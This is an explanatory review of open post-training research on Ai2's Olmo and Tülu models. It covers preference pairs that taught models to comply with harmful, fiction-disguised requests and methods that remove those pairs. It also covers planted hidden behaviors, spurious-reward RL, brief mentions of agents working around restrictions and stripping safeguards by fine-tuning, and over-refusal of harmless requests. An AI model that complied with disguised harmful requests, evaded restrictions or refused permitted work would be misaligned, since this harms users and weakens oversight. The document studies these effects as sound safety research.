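The team also planted known faults in the data. In one experiment, it altered about 5 percent of the SFT and preference data so that answers kept mentioning goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions, and several changes to DPO largely fixed the problem. But the researchers built their goblin detector from examples written for the purpose, so the experiment is better evidence that they can remove a known fault than discover an unknown one.

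### Tracing the loss of safety to individual pairs

One of the method's predictions was that DPO on Dolci would weaken refusals. The researchers found pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer declined. Many of the requests were disguised as fiction. In one, the user described an imaginary world without ethics and asked for help finding a drug dealer, and the preferred answer went along with the request.

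To find such pairs systematically, the team computed a refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. An answer's projection onto this direction is its refusal score. The team ranked all pairs by how far the rejected answer's score exceeded the preferred answer's, removed the top 5 percent (about 13,000 pairs in Dolci), and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

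It also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes the DPO loss. With $s_c$ and $s_r$ for the standardized refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the new loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)] + \lambda\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

With $\lambda = -2$, a pair whose chosen answer complies ($s_c = -1$) and whose rejected answer refuses ($s_r = 1$) gets an added term of +4, so its loss starts at 0.018 instead of 0.693. The pair is treated as if the model had already learned it, and its effect on training drops to about one twenty-eighth of the usual strength. If the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one complies, the added term is −4 and the effect nearly doubles. Reward shaping can therefore weaken one preference and strengthen its opposite, whereas removing pairs can only stop the model from learning from them.

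The first figure in each cell of the table is the average percentage of harmful responses across the safety tests (lower is better). The second is the percentage of harmless requests the model answered on a separate test (higher is better).

| Model | After SFT | After ordinary DPO | DPO without the worst 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Dolci | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
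| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

DPO made all four models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests. Some of this was an improvement, since the SFT models had refused about a tenth of the harmless requests. Removing 5 percent of the preference pairs undid the increase in harmful responses and kept much of the gain in compliance with harmless requests. It also preserved most or all of DPO's gains in general ability. For example, Olmo 3 7B's average on 17 reasoning tests rose from 54.1 to 62.9 with ordinary DPO and to 63.3 with the filtered data.

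Bhalla and colleagues favor reward shaping, which produced the fewest harmful responses. But it left three of the four models answering fewer harmless requests than before DPO, and Olmo 3 7B refused about a fifth of them. For a general-purpose chatbot, filtering looks like the better choice. The figures for the two smaller models are probably slightly too favorable, because the team tried several settings and reported the best. For the two larger models, it tried only one setting of each of these methods, and the improvement was still large.

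The pairs that reduced safety are consistent with an earlier guess that Tülu 3's safety fell because GPT-4o's rating criteria did not reward declining a harmful request. However, the researchers did not rewrite the criteria and rate the answers again, so the experiment shows which pairs reduced safety but not why GPT-4o preferred those answers.

### A change that nobody had thought to test for

The prompt-based version of the method turned up a pattern that no developer would have written a safety test for. In a group of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, the preferred answers told the story in vivid detail and the rejected ones politely declined.

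The effect was modest. On a seven-point scale of how fully answers displayed the genre's typical elements, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.26 after SFT on Dolci and 3.87 after DPO. Ai2's post about the study (2026) describes this as a change in Olmo, but the paper reports it for the Llama model.

Filtering barely helped. Removing the whole group, 0.3 percent of the preference data, left the score at 3.91, and removing prompts with telltale keywords brought it to 3.83. Bhalla and colleagues then searched the SFT data and found a substantially larger collection of similar stories. They suggest that the model learned the behavior during SFT and that other preference pairs then strengthened it. Testing this would require removing the stories from the SFT data and repeating both stages.

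Three other habits were also hard to remove. In answers to 100 requests for resources on sensitive topics, DPO raised the number of broken links from 37 to 412, and removing 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained links lowered it only to 354. The model also began praising people who asked nonsensical physics questions. Its success rate at naming well-known AI benchmarks from descriptions with the names removed rose from 8 to 25 percent, which complicates later tests on those benchmarks. The method was much better at finding narrow problems than at fixing them. Of the fixes for these four habits, only the one for the links had a statistically significant effect.

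Different steps of the study needed different parts of Ai2's release:

| Step | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|
| Obtain a model from just before DPO | SFT checkpoints for Olmo and Tülu, SFT data for Llama |
| Predict what DPO will change | Both answers in every preference pair |
| Check the prediction | Preference data and training recipe, to run DPO |
| Find the harmful pairs and test their removal | The same data and recipe, and the SFT checkpoint |
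| Measure safety and general ability | Ai2's public test software |
| Look for the source of the fan-fiction habit | SFT data |

Goodfire could have done almost none of the study with only the finished weights, except measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Leon Bergen, a lead author of the study, told Ai2 that because the pipeline was open, "we didn't have to guess" which component had caused an effect. But none of the steps required pretraining data, and the method worked on a Llama model whose pretraining data are secret. The study is strong evidence for publishing post-training recipes, but it provides little evidence about whether developers must publish everything else.

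### The same decline in other checkpoints

An earlier project had found a related problem in OLMo 2. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), compared the 7-billion-parameter model's SFT and DPO checkpoints on harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The SFT model usually refused these, but the DPO model complied far more often. Without the formatting instruction, both refused. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

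Xiao and Aranguri took 150 requests on which the two checkpoints behaved differently. For each, they subtracted the internal activity associated with the SFT model's answer from that associated with the DPO model's answer, and they averaged the results into one direction. They did the same subtraction for the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. Then they changed the data and repeated DPO:

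- Removing the 30,000 closest matches cut harmful responses by 63 percent.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the closest matches cut them by 78 percent, with a small loss in school mathematics.
- Removing the answers of four of the 20 language models that had written the data cut them by 84 percent.

The last of these was possible only because the dataset records which model wrote each answer, a detail developers might easily leave out of a release. Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs with an LLM judge and with a method based on training gradients. Those rankings worked better when they removed the fewest pairs but worse when they removed 30,000, and they cost at least ten times as much to run.

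*Where do LLM values come from*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, followed Olmo 3 7B Instruct through all its stages and found the same pattern. The two rounds of SFT made the model safer, as measured by refusals, and DPO made it less safe. Counting the Tülu 3 team's own scores, preference tuning weakened refusals in three generations of Ai2 models. The agreement is persuasive, but this study and the Dolci study, both Goodfire projects, are not fully independent because Aranguri worked on both.

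### Random rewards and the contamination question

Work on RLVR depends more heavily on pretraining data. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Some of the researchers, including Lambert, worked at Ai2, and others at the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley, so this was only partly outside research.

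Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers that matched an incorrect solution raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Incorrect and random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, so Shao and colleagues advise researchers to test such methods on several families of models.

Their explanation starts with GRPO, the training algorithm. The model writes several answers to a question, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The effects of random rewards should cancel out over time, except that GRPO also limits how far it pushes each token's probability in one round, and the limit on increases restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops getting upward pushes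 once it reaches 0.024. For a token at 0.9, the ceiling would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code, which it doesn't run, and it is more accurate when it writes this way. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post on Interconnects, that training with spurious rewards raised the share of such solutions from about 65 percent to more than 90 percent. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an odd prompt, with no training, improved the MATH-500 score by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt, so the model evidently had much of the ability from the start.

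Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that Qwen saw the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly made problems, which could not have been in Qwen's training data, and found that only correct rewards produced steady gains. The two explanations are compatible, since recalling a memorized answer may be one of the habits that GRPO strengthens. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in Qwen that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination.

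The dispute depends on whether Qwen's earlier training data contained the problems, which neither side can check. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* counts a question as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before RLVR and right afterward, but a model that had learned to reason better would produce the same result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* treats its training problems as clean because they do not appear among the sources Qwen's developers listed, an inference that depends on the list being complete.

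Because Olmo's pretraining data are public, researchers could run a controlled experiment, although it would not show what Qwen was trained on. They could add the test questions to one copy of Olmo's later pretraining data, add code-style solutions to a second, and leave a third unchanged, then train a model on each and give all three models random rewards. If only the first model improved, contamination would be the better explanation, but if the second did too, memorized answers could not be the only cause.

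Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty investigated where a model's social reasoning comes from, meaning its ability to interpret beliefs, emotions and everyday moral choices. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document shaped the model's answer to a given question, and added up the estimates to see which kinds of document mattered. The study is about pretraining data more than preference tuning. Its results are estimates, whereas the Goodfire researchers removed the suspect data and trained again.

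### Reruns and random seeds

Outside researchers have rerun parts of Ai2's recipes. Bhalla and colleagues repeated the DPO stage for Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 70B, and used the resulting models as baselines. They also used Dolci to run both SFT and DPO on Llama 3.1 8B. Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO for OLMo 2 7B. In each case, the rerun model was more willing than its SFT predecessor to answer harmful requests, as Ai2's released checkpoints had been. The reruns are useful confirmation of the DPO stage, but neither team repeated a recipe from pretraining through RLVR.

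*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows why being able to change a model's original recipe can matter. The researchers planted hidden behaviors in models and tested whether interpretability tools could find them. They could plant a behavior in OLMo by altering its original post-training, but with Google's Gemma they had to start from the finished model and add another round of DPO, using OLMo's preference data. How easily the tools found a behavior depended strongly on how it had been trained in. Safety researchers often test detection tools on planted behaviors, but a tool that finds a behavior added to a finished model may do worse on one that arose during ordinary training.

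Results can also vary with the random seed, as the Tülu 3 team's 70B SFT runs showed. Goodfire's main safety results give one figure for each setting, with no range across seeds. The increase in harmful responses for Tülu 3 70B, from 7.4 to 19.7 percent, is probably too large to be due to the seed. The increase for Olmo 3 7B, from 12.0 to 13.2 percent, could easily be due to the seed, so the 32B model is stronger evidence that DPO made Olmo 3 less safe.

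## Limits of scale, cost, borrowed models and misuse

The outside studies of Ai2's recipes examine models well behind the leading ones, an objection Lambert raises himself. In his farewell post on Interconnects, he writes that the gap between public post-training recipes and those of the leading labs is about as wide as it has ever been, and growing. In his November talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), he adds that complete frontier post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes. He shows a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from 5 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 percent to 7 percent.

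### The lag behind the frontier

Leading developers now also use a different kind of recipe. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who was then leaving Ai2 too, describe a method that several developers adopted in 2026, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The developer trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding. A single student model then writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities toward those of the relevant specialist. For prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the quantity to minimize is

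$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{T(x)}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $T(x)$ is the specialist for that kind of prompt, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for the whole answer.

Timbers says that almost every leading recipe except Olmo 3's has dropped DPO and moved preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that DPO helps Olmo because its SFT answers come from other companies' models and leave "rough edges" for DPO to smooth out. Timbers suspects the change is partly fashion, since Nvidia reported large gains from a traditional RLHF stage in one of its 2026 models.

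Marin is a nonprofit-funded project that builds models in public. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Marin's Snowball model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The estimate is rough. Snowball's average rank across Marin's tests was 8.13, against 8.93 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (lower is better), but a difference must be at least 4.14 to be statistically significant. Snowball is presumably further behind the largest closed models.

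A lag of a year matters more for some findings than for others. The finding most likely to carry over is that preference data can unintentionally weaken refusals. This effect appeared in Ai2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with no sign of fading at larger sizes. Those experiments used DPO. A reward model trained on the same pairs would probably learn the same bias and pass it on through reinforcement learning, but that still needs to be tested.

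The Tülu 3 team found that RLVR can damage skills it doesn't reward, and this finding also seems likely to hold. According to Interconnects, developers turned to specialist models partly because training mathematics, coding and other tasks in one run eventually improves some skills at the expense of others.

Exact settings, the ranking of DPO against PPO and the size of each stage's gains are much less likely to transfer. In *Research in the Wild*, slides on their work for Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) note that one SFT dataset can give worse results than another before DPO but much better results after it. A conclusion about one stage can therefore depend on the other stages, and frontier recipes have more stages.

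Ai2's main recipes are least informative about long tasks. Lambert cites figures from Microsoft, where a typical software-engineering attempt during training lasts 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with two minutes and one turn for instruction-following. A model can finish each of Tülu 3's RLVR tasks in one turn, so studying that recipe will not show researchers why an agent works around a restriction two hours into a job.

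### What a rerun costs

Morrison has studied costs as a first author, so these papers reflect his own interests more clearly than the large team papers do. For *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison, Na and colleagues measured the power that Ai2's processors used in building models of up to 13 billion parameters. They estimated that the 813 development runs, the experiments before final training, had about half the environmental impact of the training itself. In total, the models accounted for 493 metric tons of carbon emissions.

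For Olmo 3, the figure was 4,251 tons. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development took 82 percent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), excluding synthetic data generation. That is double its share in the earlier study, which was about 41 percent of GPU-hours. The paper gives the earlier figure as about 50 percent, but that is a proportion of training's impact, not of the total.

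The final runs used much less compute. The table converts their GPU-hours into time on a single eight-GPU server. This is only a guide to scale, since the larger jobs would need more machines.

| Final run for Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | Time on one eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| 32B base model, including a first round of SFT | 1,120,912 | 16 years |
| 7B base model, including a first round of SFT | 246,513 | 3.5 years |
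| Rest of post-training, 32B Think | 96,561 | 1.4 years |
| Rest of post-training, 7B Think | 10,046 | 52 days |
| Rest of post-training, 32B Instruct | 7,128 | 37 days |
| Rest of post-training, 7B Instruct | 4,169 | 22 days |

University groups could plausibly repeat the last three, but few could repeat the first. The Think models cost more because they write answers averaging over 10,000 tokens during RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, writing those answers used 87 percent of the energy in its own post-training.

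But one rerun is rarely enough. Testing ten changes to the 32B Instruct recipe with three random seeds each would take about 214,000 GPU-hours, or three years on the same server. Restarting from a released checkpoint and repeating only DPO, as Goodfire did, takes far less compute.

The best reply to the cost objection is that publishing the team's results saves others from repeating its experiments. The same figures show that development accounted for 97.1 percent of the computing for DPO, or about 33 GPU-hours of experiments for every GPU-hour in the final runs. Outsiders can also reuse the synthetic data, which took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a supercomputer with a different type of processor.

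Morrison has also worked on making trained models cheaper to change. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues started with a post-trained 7-billion-parameter model. For each of four skills (mathematics, code, tool use and safety), they trained a separate copy of the feed-forward layers, which make up much of the network. They kept the original layers frozen as a fifth "expert", merged all five into one model, and trained a small router that sets how much each expert contributes to each token.

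The compute saved grows with the number of skills. If each skill takes one unit of compute to train and a developer adds four, one at a time, retraining on everything after each addition takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units. Training only the new expert each time takes 4 units in total, plus a little for the router. In practice an expert takes somewhat more than one unit, because it trains alongside the frozen layers.

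The merged model averaged 49.1 across seven groups of tests, compared with 50.5 after retraining everything, including the late stage of pretraining, and 47.8 after repeating post-training alone. Replacing only the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the other scores by no more than two points. Adding the safety expert raised the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0 and left the other scores almost unchanged.

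This shows that a developer can retrain one skill with little compute, at least at this size. It is less useful for research on preference tuning, because the pipeline has no preference-tuning stage and the safety expert was trained only with SFT. The merged model also scored 38.7 on chat, down from 48.9 before the new training, and it takes a lot of compute to run because it needs at least four of its five experts active to perform well.

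Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*, accept that openness can bring transparency and let people reuse and extend a system, but they argue that it does not reduce the control a few large companies have over the computing power needed to build and run AI. They are writing about open AI in general, and Ai2's experience supports their point, since it trained Olmo 3 on Nvidia processors in a commercial data center. But Ai2's researchers claim that recipes make alignment methods easier to study, which can be true even if everyone still rents the same hardware. The argument does more to weaken any hope that open recipes will let the public build rivals to the leading models.

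### Other companies' answers and preferences

An open recipe can also depend on closed or partly closed models. One reason, according to Hall (2026) in *There is no posttraining data commons*, is that post-training needs tasks instead of documents, and there is no public stock of tasks comparable to the decades of public writing available for pretraining. About 60 percent of GPT-3's training data, for example, came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Feuer reports that some newer AI companies buy closed datasets from brokers.

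Ai2 has relied heavily on other developers' models. Tülu 3 started from Llama 3.1, and Geng and Lambert count 22 models in the pool that generated answers for its preference data. Olmo 3 uses Ai2's own base model, but Lambert says on Interconnects that its SFT data came largely from Qwen and DeepSeek, whose training data are secret. One problem Geng and Lambert report is that models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

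Some of Olmo 3's preference pairs come from delta learning, in which the larger of two models supplies the preferred answer and no judge compares them. In one experiment, Geng and Lambert's student model scored 76.0 percent on school mathematics. Training it to imitate answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the score to 70.3, and imitating a 1-billion-parameter one lowered it to 46.4. But DPO with the 3-billion model's answers as preferred and the 1-billion model's as rejected raised the score to 81.5. The student apparently learned from the difference between the two models' answers, although neither model was better than the student.

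Pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model is a clever way to improve a student model's mathematics, but "preference" is a misleading word for what the pairs teach. The student learns whatever distinguishes the two models, including any difference in how they treat harmful requests. A researcher can trace a habit back to a pair and to the model that wrote each answer, but would need private data from that model's developer to learn why it answered as it did.

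This is a serious limit on the claim that open data let outsiders trace behavior to its source. Outsiders can still trace it far enough to run useful experiments, such as Goodfire's removal of four models' answers from OLMo 2's preference data. Open-weight models are also better to borrow from than closed ones, because anyone who keeps a copy of Qwen can generate its answers again, while nobody can repeat GPT-4o's ratings once OpenAI withdraws the model.

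Because Ai2's recipes rely on machine judges, they offer little insight into human feedback, such as what happens when raters disagree or favor answers that flatter them. An outside group could study this by having people rate a sample of the Tülu 3 or Dolci pairs and repeating DPO with their choices. The gap may matter less, however, because Lambert suspects that leading labs now also use much more synthetic preference data than human data. If he is right, using machine judges makes Ai2's recipes more representative of current practice.

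### Misuse

Public weights and recipes can help people remove a model's safeguards or build a capable model without any. Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, warns in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) that safeguards learned in training may not survive later fine-tuning, whether someone removes them deliberately or ordinary training erodes them. The company is offering researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on this and related problems. Its warning carries some weight because it has a commercial reason to play the problem down. The warning applies to open-weight models in general, not to Ai2's in particular.

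Publishing a recipe creates a risk of misuse, because a method that finds the preference pairs that weaken refusals could also help someone who wants to weaken them. But people can fine-tune any open-weight model without knowing its recipe, so the recipe probably adds little to what a determined person could already do. Thinking Machines calls this added danger marginal risk and lists it as something researchers should learn to measure.

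Ai2's best defense against concerns about misuse is that its models are not the strongest available at present, so someone with bad intentions would do better to start from a leading open-weight model. This defense is awkward because the same lag makes Ai2's recipes less relevant to frontier safety. It will also no longer hold if Lambert and others succeed in closing the gap, and they will then need a better one.

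Public data could supply part of a safeguard against misuse. Thinking Machines suggests filtering hazardous material out of training data so that a model never acquires a dangerous skill, then fine-tuning the model to check whether the skill is absent or only suppressed. Researchers need access to the training data to run the whole experiment. Lambert has not treated the matter as settled, and he opens his Harvard lecture by asking which patterns of AI development people should control and whether open technology platforms can be controlled at all.

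### Selected access to closed labs

Closed labs could instead let chosen outsiders test their models during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reports that OpenAI promised to do this on September 22 and was talking to groups including METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Ten days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. OpenAI named no partner and set no terms of access in the September 22 announcement.

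Anthropic had already said it would pay the consulting company Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to provide evaluators who work inside Anthropic. In the same announcement, it conceded that the money ought to come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist.

| | Public recipe | Selected access |
|---|---|---|
| Models under study | Behind the frontier | The company's newest, possibly before release |
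| Who decides who takes part | Nobody | The company |
| Rerunning training with one change | Anyone with enough computing power | Only if the company agrees |
| Checking someone else's result | Anyone | Only others whom the company admits |
| Publishing the result | No permission needed | Depends on the terms |

Selected access is clearly better for judging whether a particular frontier model is dangerous, since no experiment on Olmo can settle that. Public release is better for finding out how training methods work, because other groups can repeat an experiment and look for mistakes. The two could support each other. An evaluator inside OpenAI who had seen DPO weaken refusals in Ai2's models would have good reason to ask for the preference data and for checkpoints from before and after preference training. OpenAI's promise of "technical safety assessments" does not make clear whether the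 company would hand these over.

### Who maintains open recipes now

Ai2 is still releasing research models, but post-training is less prominent in its latest work. On November 30, 2026, it announced four releases over one week, covering small language models, agents for research and web browsing, and a model that handles images. The first was Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with checkpoints from throughout training. Ai2 presented none of the four releases as a successor to the Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 post-training recipes. Lambert writes on Interconnects that he never got another big post-training project under way after Olmo 3. He and Timbers have left Ai2, while Morrison's two 2026 papers still list him at Ai2 and the University of Washington.

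Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit for post-training research. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) names six neglected questions, including how developers give a model its character and how that affects safety and trust. Another is how to produce open tasks for reinforcement learning at scale, which would address the shortage Hall describes.

Marin goes further than Ai2 in documenting its process as it happens. According to Feuer, the project has recorded more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, each with its data, code and design decisions. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models, most of which got worse on at least some tests. Someone studying how a behavior arose could trace it through that chain, including the steps that brought no improvement. Snowball was also the first Marin model with substantial contributions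 from researchers outside Stanford University and Open Athena, which publishes Feuer's post.

The closest match to Ai2's work on preference tuning is now Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing center. The core team includes Valentina Pyatkin, a co-author of both RewardBench papers. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), who present the models in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. Their release includes the SFT data, the preference pairs, the larger pool of rated answers the pairs were drawn from, and checkpoints from several stages of post-training.

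Apertus also has a public charter that sets out how the models should behave. The Apertus team trained the 8-billion-parameter model to follow this charter in a final stage after DPO, and released the checkpoints from before and after that stage. Outsiders can therefore measure the effect of training on a written set of values separately from the effect of preference pairs.
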